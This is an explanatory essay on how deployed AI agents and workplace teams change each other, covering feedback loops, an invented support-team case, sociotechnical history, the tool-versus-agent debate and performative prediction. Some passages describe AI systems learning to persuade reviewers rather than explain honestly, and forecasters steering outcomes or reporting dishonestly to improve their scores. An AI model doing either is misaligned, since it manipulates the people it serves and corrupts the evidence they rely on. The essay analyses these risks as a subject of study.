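# How people and deployed AI agents change each other, and the work around them

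## What it means for people and AI agents to change each other

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools. When an organisation deploys an agent (puts it into real use), the people around it adjust. They word requests differently, drop some steps of the job and add others, and may fall out of practice at tasks the agent now does. These adjustments change the agent's input, the examples its developers can use to improve it, and what the organisation counts as good work. When the changes in both people and agents last, and each side's changes cause further changes in the other, researchers call the process human-AI co-evolution.

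Researchers have not settled on terms for how people and AI agents change each other. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works from several fields and had to reconcile their terms before comparing them, because different groups used "personalisation" and "co-adaptation" for the same thing.

### Agents, chatbots and recommenders

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) describe an agent in practice as a language model with access to tools, such as a database, a payment service or a program that runs code. The tools determine what the agent can do and what it can find out.

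Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. A chatbot can explain the refund policy. A recommender, which ranks items a person might want, can put three help articles at the top of the screen. An agent can look up the order, query the courier's system, issue the refund and write to the customer. Wang and Lu (2025), in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, distinguish agents from chatbots by who manages the task. Chatbot users have to track their own progress through a conversation, whereas an agent breaks the task into parts, calls tools and monitors progress. Wang and Lu also complain that users of agents rarely see the reasons for a step and cannot revise it midway.

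The usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR, found that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR's original chart showed the length of task doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new version adds far longer tasks and shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. Models lag on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reported that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2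 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### From writing machines to recommenders

The idea that people and their tools develop together is much older than AI agents. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) proposed to improve human problem-solving by treating a trained person and that person's language, methods and physical tools as one system. He imagined a typewriter with a reading stylus that could copy lines from earlier drafts. Besides typing faster, a writer who owned one could put thoughts into a first draft in any order and sort them out afterwards. Easy copying would also make it practical to keep files of reusable material, which would support more complicated ways of working. Engelbart argued that a change in one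 simple capability affects the higher-level tasks that rely on it, and that those tasks can then use other simple capabilities that had been of no use before.

He also described how people change their tools. New equipment normally enters the market slowly, people gradually change their habits, and those changes eventually create demand for more radical equipment. So people and tools already changed each other in 1962, but a typewriter didn't adapt to its owner. People changed tools through the purchases of many strangers, which took years.

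*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines its subject as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". The paper describes a loop in which people's choices on a platform produce data, the platform trains a recommender on that data, the recommender's suggestions influence people's next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training.

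Librarians, friends and television advertisements have always influenced what people choose, as Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that AI magnifies five aspects of the old process:

- **Pervasiveness:** recommenders are part of every kind of online platform, from social media to maps.
- **Persuasiveness:** data on individual choices allow highly personal suggestions, which people are more inclined to follow.
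- **Traceability:** platforms hold a lasting record of what the system suggested and what people then did.
- **Speed:** a platform can retrain its system with little or no human oversight and deliver new suggestions at once.
- **Complexity:** huge numbers of users meet huge numbers of items, and the possible interactions multiply.

Pedreschi and colleagues wrote mainly about recommenders. They set aside tools that assist with one specific task, such as medical diagnosis software, because such tools do not affect everybody's daily decisions. An agent in an office resembles those tools at least as much as a social media feed, so not all five features carry over unchanged. Traceability does carry over, and probably increases, since software can log every step an agent takes. Pervasiveness takes a different form because the agent may be involved in every stage of one team's work and nobody else's.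 Persuasiveness matters less wherever the agent can act without persuading anyone.

That last difference changes the loop. With a recommender, nothing happens until somebody clicks, and the click is also the data. When an agent issues a refund, the money moves before any staff member has decided whether it should. The log shows the agent's action and, at most, that nobody objected, which could mean either approval or inattention. The agent also changes the information it later relies on, so a label it attaches to a customer's record in March is part of its evidence in June. People respond by changing what they hand over to the agent, how they phrase it and what they check, which is a bigger change than choosing differently from a recommender's list.

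### A test for co-evolution

Co-evolution in the strict sense requires lasting change on both sides, and each side's change must be partly an effect of the other. A little notation makes the requirement exact. Let $H_t$ stand for the people's habits, skills and rules in period $t$, let $A_t$ stand for the agent as it is in that period, and let $X_t$ stand for outside events. Then

$$H_{t+1} = f(H_t, A_t, X_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = g(A_t, H_t, X_t).$$

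People and agents co-evolve if $A_t$ has a real effect in the first equation, $H_t$ has a real effect in the second, and both effects outlast the task that produced them. This means that each would have ended up different if the other had been different.

The agent's side, $A_t$, includes its standing instructions, stored memory, tools and permissions as well as its model. A manager who rewrites the instructions because staff have begun to phrase things differently has therefore changed the agent. Miehling and colleagues distinguish contextual adaptation, in which a language model adjusts to the conversation so far without changing its parameters, from parametric adaptation, which changes them. Contextual adaptation normally disappears when the conversation ends and lasts only if something preserves it, such as a memory file that the agent reads at the start of the next task.

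Adoption alone does not pass the test, because a team can use an agent every day for a year and leave its own routines and the agent's settings much as they were. Change on both sides is not enough either. Suppose a vendor replaces the model for all its customers each spring, and the team reorganises itself around the agent. Both have changed, but the new model's arrival belongs to $X_t$ unless the team's conduct helped bring it about.

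One-sided adaptation is easier to find than mutual adaptation. For example, staff learn which phrasings a fixed agent handles well, or an agent learns a person's preferences from their edits while the person carries on as before. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 12 documented people adapting to the AI, 8 documented the AI adapting to people, and 7 documented mutual adaptation. In the other 23, neither side adapted because the study ended after a single round. The count of 7 overstates the evidence for co-evolution, since one work is a theory of whole populations and another concerns positions that shifted over the rounds of a mediated discussion. Only 11 of the 50 looked beyond a single episode, so the rest cannot show whether any change lasted.

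People and agents also adjust to each other within a single task. *Socioduality* (Çögenli, 2026) identifies the smallest unit of this exchange as a move by one party, a reply, and a further move that the reply observably helps shape. For example, a clerk asks the agent for a shorter letter, the agent cuts it, and the clerk notices that the delivery date is missing and asks for it back. Both have adjusted, but by the next morning the exchange may have left no trace in either. For this reason, Çögenli distinguishes such exchanges from co-evolution, but allows that many of them may contribute to it.

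Two other uses of "co-evolution" can mislead. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the term to agents that evolve alongside other agents, their tasks or their sources of feedback, whether or not people are involved. *Human Evolution Should be Treated as a Goal in Human-AI Co-Evolution* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a goal in which people gain new abilities as they delegate more, from the critical thinking needed to judge a chatbot's answer to the systems thinking needed to govern many agents at once. The test above doesn't require people to improve, so a team that gets steadily worse at its job along with its agent would pass.

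### Loops within loops

A deployed agent is part of several feedback loops, which are processes whose results become part of their own later inputs. Miehling and colleagues begin with the innermost loop, in which the agent acts, senses the result and adapts its next action. This loop affects, and is affected by, others that involve the agent's users, other agents and the wider environment. They draw on systems theory, the study of how wholes arise from interacting parts, and argue mainly that developers who examine a model on its own will underestimate both what it can do alongside people and other agents and what can go wrong.

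The paper argues that this could happen through delegation. An agent that receives a task from a person may split it up and set a subgoal for a second agent, which may do the same for a third. Each agent chooses only the means to the goal it was given, yet the group as a whole generates goals, and the person's original instruction constrains those goals less as the chain gets longer. This is a position paper, and it draws more on psychology, biology and control engineering than on observation of agents at work. Its description of nested loops is convincing, but it does not try to measure how strongly the loops interact in a real office.

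Moghaddam and Alipour distinguish a fast loop, in which a system observes and intervenes, from a slow one, in which the system and the people learn from the outcome. They illustrate both with an imagined factory aisle that workers share with robots. Within a shift, the robots leave more room around a technician who cuts corners. Across shifts, the software learns from workers who keep waving a robot aside. Over months, the workers learn where the robots give way and begin to depend on it.

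In an office, people and AI agents also change each other through the organisation's roles and rules, and often through retraining, which updates a model on new data that its earlier versions may have helped produce. The durations below are rough estimates for an office.

| Loop | What comes back as input | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The result of one action shapes the next | Seconds to minutes per step |
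| Between agent and user | Corrections shape the next draft, and the user learns what to ask for | Minutes within a task, weeks for a habit |
| Across the organisation | Managers revise roles, checks and targets, which changes what staff send to the agent | Weeks to a year |
| Through retraining | Records of past use become training material for the next version | Weeks to months, as the operator decides |

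The retraining row is the least certain. Pedreschi and colleagues note that outsiders have no information on how often platforms retrain their recommenders, which makes the loop hard to study.

The fast loops feed the slow ones, which then shape the fast ones. If one clerk discovers that the agent handles short sentences better, little changes. But if the whole team writes that way for six months and the developers train the next version on the resulting text, that version may handle short sentences well and anything else poorly. A clerk who joins in month seven then has to adapt to an agent suited to the team's style. A one-week trial would show the first clerk's discovery but none of these later effects.

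### A support team over one year

In an invented example, a ten-person customer support team gets an agent in January. The agent sorts incoming requests, drafts replies, and predicts which requests the team will settle at first contact, meaning the customer will not have to write again. Staff read each draft, then send, edit or discard it.

The agent is bad at sorting rambling customer messages that raise two problems, so staff start to reword them as short, standard lines before passing them on. At first this is a private habit of two or three people. By March it is part of the workflow (the team's usual order of steps, roles and checks), and newcomers learn it in their first week.

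By May, the team's four juniors have stopped writing first drafts for a senior colleague to correct, and instead approve the agent's drafts. Nobody decided on this change. It happened because the queue was long and the agent's drafts were available, and most of them read well.

In July the company's engineers tune the agent on the drafts that staff have accepted since January. Staff had reworded most of the requests behind those drafts, and a junior had accepted some faulty drafts because he had too little practice writing replies to see what was wrong with them. The tuned agent is noticeably better with the standard lines but no better with raw messages, so staff reword more than before.

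Meanwhile, the agent's predictions have appeared on the manager's screen every morning. In October the manager makes first-contact settlement the team's target, largely because the figure is already on the screen. Staff begin to close as many requests as they can in one reply, including some that a second exchange would have served better. They concentrate on requests that the agent marks as likely to settle, which helps those predictions come true. This is a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. When the engineers next tune the agent, the accepted drafts will be the ones that close a request quickly.

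By the test above, January is adoption. March is one-sided adaptation, because the staff have changed but the agent has not. Co-evolution starts in July, when the staff's new habits change the agent and the changed agent reinforces those habits. In October, the manager chose the target freely, but based it on a figure that the agent had put on the screen. Engelbart's scheme made little room for this influence, since he took the problem-solving system to be subject to human purpose and will.

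In December, the share of requests settled at first contact was much higher than a year earlier. But the company had also simplified its returns policy in June, which would have reduced repeat messages even without the agent, and nobody kept a set of requests away from the agent for comparison.

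## When a tool becomes a participant

The support team's manager picked a target partly because the agent had put the figure on the screen. A stopwatch can influence a target in much the same way, and it is still a tool, something people use for their own purposes. So the agent's influence on the target isn't enough to show that it had become more than a tool. A participant in a practice is something whose conduct others anticipate and adjust to, and which helps determine the practice's aims. A practice is any shared activity with its own standards, such as answering customers or mining coal.

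The case for calling some AI agents participants is short:

1. An artificial system is a participant in a practice if it chooses among actions over time, other people anticipate its choices and adjust to them, and its contributions affect what the practice aims at.
2. Some deployed agents do all of this.
3. So some deployed agents are participants.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute must be about the premises themselves. The first is a definition that covers only artificial systems, so a temporary worker who follows instructions for a week and takes part in a practice without affecting its aims is not a counterexample. People also belong to a practice on other grounds. For example, they can refuse an instruction, and their colleagues owe them reasons. A more serious worry is that the definition is too loose, since machines have been changing work for centuries.

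### Coal faces and hospital scanners

In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist who helped found London's Tavistock Institute, and Ken Bamforth, a miner with a fellowship there, published a detailed descriptive study of mechanised coal mining in Britain. They compared miners' tasks and relationships under the older hand methods with those under the longwall method, in which machines helped extract coal along one very long face. *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast, recounts the findings. Under the hand methods, small teams had worked close together and done every task themselves. The longwall method scattered the men over long distances and three shifts, so nobody saw the whole job. Efficiency rose, but morale suffered and miners blamed and fought one another. The mines also added layers of management because managers could no longer observe the entire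 operation.

The machinery did not determine all of this. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men had formed a single group that shared its pay equally and rotated tasks and shifts as they saw fit. Work outside the production cycle, such as clearing coal left by an earlier shift, took up 32% of the divided team's time and less than 1% of the single group's. Absence was 20% of possible shifts in the divided team and 8.2% in the single group. The divided team went 12 weeks before it missed a cut, and the single group went 65.

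The comparison is good evidence about where the miners' aims came from, though two coal faces are a small sample and men who choose to form a group may get on unusually well. In the divided team, the men who undercut the coal earned by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some of it for the next group to dig out. The men who shovelled coal earned by the ton and cared little how their roof supports would affect the next shift. In the single group, men using the same cutting machines thought ahead to the next shift, because everybody's pay depended on the whole cycle. Pay and grouping therefore helped determine what each man was trying to achieve. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray found that British miners' groups kept much of their control over the work through several new technologies, but lost it when managers imposed full automation, with surveillance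 that made the work visible.

In his 1986 study, Stephen Barley followed the introduction of CT scanners at two Massachusetts hospitals. He shadowed doctors and technologists (the staff who operate imaging equipment) before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months after they went into use. He sorted their exchanges into recurring scripts and tracked what share of operating decisions the doctors made. Black, Carlile and Repenning retell the study and build a formal model on it in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (2004).

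At the hospital Barley called Suburban, one radiologist and two of the four technologists already had experience with CT scanning, and within three weeks the radiologist and the technologists were solving problems together. Then five radiologists without CT experience began to rotate through the unit. The technologists taught them discreetly and sometimes even interpreted scans for them. The new radiologists, anxious about making a serious mistake, grew hostile and withdrew to their office, which left the technologists to decide how to run the scans.

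At the other hospital, Urban, two doctors had all the expertise. They gave the eight technologists orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists kept asking what to do next, so the doctors concluded that they weren't trying to learn and controlled them more tightly. The doctors' control eased only after the hospital moved four technologists elsewhere and brought in inexperienced radiologists, who asked the remaining technologists for help. Even then, Urban's doctors stayed in the scanning area and kept more of their traditional authority than Suburban's did.

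Barley suggested that the distribution of expertise between the two occupations explained the difference. A model by Black and colleagues supports his explanation. In the model, a hospital benefits soonest when doctors and technologists are similarly skilled at operating the scanner. Evidence from two hospitals cannot prove the explanation, but it is enough to refute the idea that a scanner always produces the same division of authority.

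In both studies a machine reshaped a practice, so reshaping a practice cannot be enough to make a machine a participant. The hospital staff had to learn how the scanner worked and how to anticipate one another, and Suburban's doctors sometimes blamed technologists for the scanner's faults. But a scanner carries out the settings somebody enters and doesn't choose among alternatives. Nobody at either hospital revised the purpose of a scan because of what the machine had selected.

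### Latour and Orlikowski

The French sociologist Bruno Latour defined an actor more broadly, as whatever makes a difference, which researchers discover by looking. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* recounts his 2005 complaint that if only humans with intentions can act, it is hard to see how a hammer, a door closer or a list could. His approach is useful for studying work because it keeps researchers from overlooking what equipment does. But it counts the coal cutter and the scanner as actors along with the staff, so the term covers all participants and a larger number of things that are not participants.

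Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology in organisations, at first held a view close to Barley's, that people and technology change each other. She later treated the social and the material as inseparable in everyday practice. One of her cases was a company whose employees could not stop checking their BlackBerry phones. Critics say her later approach defines technology vaguely and neglects wider social structures.

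A team can ask what would have gone differently with another agent, or with none, even if the answer is hard to get and depends on the team. So the first premise can still refer to a system's own contributions, despite Orlikowski's later view that an agent can't be separated from the people around it, which would imply that it has none. Her work does show the need to examine the agent as a particular group uses it, since the same software could be a participant in one office and a tool in another.

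### From a thermostat to an agent that starts its own tasks

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency through seven capacities instead of a single scale. A system may have each to a different degree: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring itself, learning, and doing all of these without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch hardly counts as an agent because its response is fixed. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has a modest share of these capacities, and Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent. Decision-making and planning matter most for participation, because people can anticipate a system's choices only if it makes choices.

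| System | Chooses among actions over time | Others anticipate its choices and adjust | Affects what the practice aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it has a fixed response | People adjust to the temperature | No |
| Satellite navigation | It ranks routes and the driver decides | Yes, among drivers and residents | Rarely |
| Recommender | Yes, but only by ranking items | Yes, especially people who make the items | Often |
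| Coding agent with memory | Yes, within a task that someone sets | Yes, once a team relies on it | In some teams |
| Agent that opens tasks and messages colleagues | Yes, including what to start | Yes, if colleagues act on the messages | Yes, if its tasks enter their plans |

Satellite navigation can change a whole city's traffic. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that countless drivers follow the directions, and that people in many places, especially Los Angeles, accuse the apps of making traffic worse. But the apps mostly affect which route drivers take, and seldom change where they want to go.

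The recommender is a harder case to classify. People who make videos for a living study which videos rank highly and change their titles, lengths and subjects to match. After a few years, "a good video" may mean one that the system promotes. By the definition, the recommender is then a participant in video-making, though a limited one because it can only rank videos. The company chose what the ranking rewards and could change it at any time, which is a reason to hold the company responsible. But the recommender still counts as a participant, because the makers adjust to particular rankings that nobody at the company picked.

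A coding agent writes, runs and corrects programs. Suppose its stored notes record a team's preference for small changes, and engineers begin to split their work into small pieces because the agent handles those well. They now anticipate its choices, though the aims are still theirs. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly specify the goals of current agents, which can choose only sub-goals and plans. But sub-goals can become goals, as when the agent writes the tests and the team comes to call a feature finished when those tests pass. By choosing the tests, the agent has helped define finished work.

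In the last case, the agent acts without a human request. For example, it might read error reports overnight, open eleven tasks and message the engineer responsible for each. If the team starts Monday's planning meeting from that list, the agent's judgement about what counts as a problem affects what the team works towards. The same agent would not be a participant in a company where the engineers divert its messages to a folder that nobody opens.

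The second premise is true if at least some real deployments resemble that Monday meeting. Choice and adjustment are fairly easy to observe, in logs and in how people prepare work for the agent. An effect on users' aims is harder to establish, because those aims also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. The premise is plausible for agents with memory and some freedom to start work, but false for many other products sold as agents.

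A yes-or-no answer also hides differences that matter to whoever runs the office. *Behind the Paper*, a post about the article *From Assistants to Agents* in the journal *AI and Ethics*, describes a framework that covers initiative, decision scope, oversight, and the attribution of responsibility. For example, two agents may both be allowed to issue refunds of up to £50, but one waits for a clerk's request while the other searches old complaints for customers to compensate. They have the same decision scope but differ in initiative, so a supervisor who checks only clerks' requests would miss everything the second agent does. The framework is relational because it attributes action to the whole arrangement of people, software and institutional rules. According to the post, human accountability can weaken while people are still present, if their roles become blurred. The framework is a way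 of describing deployments rather than a finding about them, and it gives no threshold at which a system becomes a participant.

### The case against talk of agency

Timaite and Castelle think much of this vocabulary is a mistake, and a convenient one for the companies that sell agents. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, in ways that vary by setting, rather than a property inside a model that engineers could measure or increase. In one study they cite, some people who used a chatbot afterward regarded it as an agent and others did not, so whether it is one cannot depend on the software alone.

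If agency is something people attribute, it makes sense to ask who benefits from the attribution. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customers. Saying "the agent made a mistake" leaves out the manager who removed the second check to save a salary and the vendor who advertised the product as needing no supervision. Timaite and Castelle expect companies to find such statements useful. They draw on the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from human power and accountability.

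Participation, as defined here, requires choices, other people's adjustments and an effect on aims. An observer could look for all three without settling whether the system understands anything, and they don't require a mind or moral responsibility. The philosophers John Symons and Syed AbuMusab defend a similarly minimal account of agency, which does not presume that an agent has intentions or mental representations of its own. Timaite and Castelle object that even this account treats agency as something an individual has. The objection has less force against participation, which depends partly on how other people respond. A sheepdog, for example, chooses its path and the shepherd adjusts to it, but the shepherd is responsible for paying the farmer if the dog kills lambs.

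This answers the charge of confusion better than the charge of convenience. A careful definition won't stop a press office from blaming the agent, and there may be real responsibility gaps, where no person seems fully answerable for a harm. To address both problems, an account of what an agent did should also name who gave it its permissions, who could have withdrawn them and who profited. Refusing to describe the agent's choices would make those people harder to find, because investigators often use the record of those choices to identify who allowed them.

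### Could AI systems have stayed advisers?

Well before companies sold AI agents for office work, researchers argued about whether they needed to build them. In 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group that worried about dangerously capable AI. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that the group had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. Both a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation. Given data $D$, they look for the action $A$ that scores highest on some measure $P$:

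$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} P(A; D).$$

A tool displays $A^{*}$, the action it calculates to be best, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and a person decides what to do. An agent carries out $A^{*}$ itself. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes, shows the best one and has no reason to trick the driver. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate calculating an action from carrying it out, so they could get most of the benefit of a very capable system without letting it act.

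Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose group Karnofsky had criticised, attacked the display step in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a person can't check advice that is much better than their own thinking. For example, a chess program's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If the designers instead reward the system for explanations that people accept, it may learn to produce whatever persuades them. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally advises. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without a person approving each action.

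Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, added an economic argument in 2016. Let $h$ be the share of a job's time that human review takes, and suppose that the machine's share becomes $k$ times faster. The whole job then speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k},$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. If checking a refund takes five minutes out of ten, an infinitely fast agent still leaves five minutes, so the job goes at most twice as fast. The better the machine gets, the more of the remaining delay is human, and the more a company gains by removing the person. Gwern also cites chess, where teams of a human and a program once beat either alone. By about 2007, he writes, such teams were increasingly losing through the human's errors, including slips of the mouse.

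He also argued that agents would be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that acts can choose which data to gather and what to compute. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act. It also assumes that performance is judged by the agent's own objective, and much of the original worry was that this objective might be wrong.

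A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described how the change happens in ordinary work. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The commenter had learned to do this without causing damage only after long experience and many errors.

Deployment since then has supported parts of both positions. Karnofsky was right that capable systems can run as advisers. Language models acquired broad abilities by learning to predict text, without acting in the world, contrary to what Gwern's argument about intelligence would suggest. Developers then turned those models into agents by adding tools and permissions. The separation Karnofsky relied on therefore exists, but a customer can often remove it by changing a setting.

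Gwern was right about the economic pressure toward agents. In a survey of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses, cited by Chai and Railton, 99% were exploring or developing agents. "Exploring" is a low bar, but the direction is clear. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, which warns about advanced AI, explains that agents make business sense and users want them. Gwern made an exception for cases where agents are considerably worse than the alternative, and in late 2026 that still covers much work that needs judgement. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect such limits, along with law and habit, to keep adoption gradual.

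A system kept in an advisory role can still become a participant. A recommender only advises, but it can change what a profession regards as good work. The support team's staff sent every reply themselves, and the agent still influenced their target. An agent that renames files every night acts without asking, but it isn't a participant, because nobody's aims depend on what it does. Karnofsky's distinction concerns who carries out the last step, which matters a great deal when that step is a payment or a deletion.

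## How a deployed system alters the conditions it was built for

The support team's agent only gave advice, but by October its predictions were performative, meaning that they affected the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The standard way of building a predictive model does not account for this. Developers collect past cases and treat them as random draws from a fixed distribution, which describes how often different cases occur and how they turn out. They choose the model with the lowest average error on some of those cases and test it on the rest. The test reliably indicates how the model will perform in the future only if future cases follow the same distribution.

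A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the rain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a general theory of this effect, but the worry is much older. A 2023 survey of the same name, by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that altered the outcome, and concluded that economic forecasting could not work.

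In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let $\hat{y}$ be the forecast and $R(\hat{y})$ the outcome that follows its publication, both between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast satisfies $\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$. In Simon's graphical argument, $R$ is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The argument doesn't show that only one such forecast exists or that its outcome is desirable.

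### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with one that depends on the model. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases once people act on that model's predictions, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the error the model makes on case $z$. The model's average error in use, which they call performative risk, is

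$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The model appears twice here, because it makes the predictions and also influences the cases. Ordinary retraining takes only the predictions into account. It treats the latest data as given and finds the model that fits them best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

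A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it helped produce returns the same model. It is at the optimal point if no other model would have a lower error once people had reacted to that other model. An operator can easily check stability by retraining and seeing whether the model changes, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would react to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there contain no evidence against the model.

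### The support team's forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example fits the support team. Let $x = +1$ for a plain request and $x = -1$ for a complicated one. The agent predicts that the team will settle a request at first contact with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. The true probability is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the team would settle 60% of plain requests and 40% of complicated ones if the agent's forecasts had no effect. Staff put more effort into requests that the agent rates as more likely to be settled, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much this changes the outcome. If $\varepsilon = 0.25$, each percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50% moves the share of requests settled a quarter of a point in the same direction. Retraining sets the next $\theta$ to the pattern in the latest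 records, $\mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$.

| Version of the agent | $\theta$ | Forecast for complicated requests | Complicated requests settled | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.2500 |
| First retraining | 0.1 | 40% | 37.5% | 0.2350 |
| Second retraining | 0.125 | 37.5% | 36.9% | 0.2328 |
| Third retraining | 0.131 | 36.9% | 36.7% | 0.2324 |
| Stable point, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 0.133 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0.2322 |
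| Optimal point, $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.2 | 30% | 35% | 0.2300 |

At the stable point the forecasts match the outcomes exactly. Yet the agent would have a lower error at the optimal point, where it forecasts 30% for complicated requests and the team settles 35% of them. Squared error combines the gap between the forecast and the true probability with the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster faces, which is largest when the true probability is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Exaggerated pessimism leads staff to neglect complicated requests, which then fail more often, while exaggerated optimism makes plain requests succeed more often. The exaggeration adds 0.0025 to the error, but making outcomes more predictable reduces it by 0.0047.

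A system can predict better by making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the world as it is. If half the requests are plain and half complicated, the team settles 50% of the total in every row of the table. A manager who watches only the total and the agent's accuracy would see an improvement and miss that customers with complicated problems got worse service.

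Ordinary retraining would stop at 0.133 rather than reach 0.2. But if the vendor tries several versions and keeps the one with the lowest error in use, it compares them after staff have reacted. This favors steering, even if nobody at the vendor has thought of it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that could have this effect. The usual scoring rules for forecasters reward honesty as long as forecasts don't influence events. They also give higher expected scores when outcomes are closer to certain, so a forecaster with influence gains by pushing outcomes closer to certainty.

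In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that when a forecast can influence its outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. In their simulations, the error was often more than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty if the forecaster's influence is bounded, but they showed that no such rules exist for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

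People sometimes make predictions in order to change the outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help those students. The support team could likewise put its extra effort into requests that the agent is doubtful about. That reverses the sign of the influence, to $\varepsilon = -0.25$. Retraining then converges to $\theta = 0.08$, and the team settles 42% of complicated requests instead of 36.7%. The agent's expected error rises to 0.2436, because outcomes are now closer to 50–50. Someone who compared the two arrangements by the agent's accuracy would therefore choose the one in which the team settles fewer complicated requests.

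### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. First, the error measure must curve upwards around its minimum, with curvature of at least $\gamma$, so that every batch of data has one clearly best model. Second, its gradient must change smoothly, at a rate of at most $\beta$, so that slightly different data don't push the model in a very different direction. Third, people must not react too strongly to the model. If $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data distribution moves for a given change in the model, then $\varepsilon$ must be less than $\gamma/\beta$. Each retraining then leaves at most a fraction $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of the previous distance to the stable point. In the support team's case, a quarter of the distance remains each time, so three or four rounds bring the model close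 enough. When the model's influence on people is weak, the stable point is also close to the optimal one.

Retraining can go wrong if any one of these conditions fails. Suppose staff rescue every request that the agent predicts will fail and neglect every request that it predicts will succeed. When the agent predicts failure, staff step in and the requests succeed. The next version, retrained on those results, predicts success, so staff neglect the requests and they fail. The predictions alternate indefinitely. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) describes several operators retraining their models in the same environment. A similar condition guarantees a single equilibrium in that case, and without it there may be none.

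Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, weakened the requirement that people react only slightly. He assumes that outcomes have some component that doesn't depend on the model, such as the real difficulty of a request, and adds a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions. In the notation of the example, retraining becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{\mu + \varepsilon\theta_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges whenever $|\varepsilon| < 1 + \delta$. An operator can therefore stabilise retraining under any strength of influence by raising the penalty. The result preserves the ranking of cases but not the actual probabilities. If staff respond more strongly to forecasts about some kinds of request than others, even the ranking can change.

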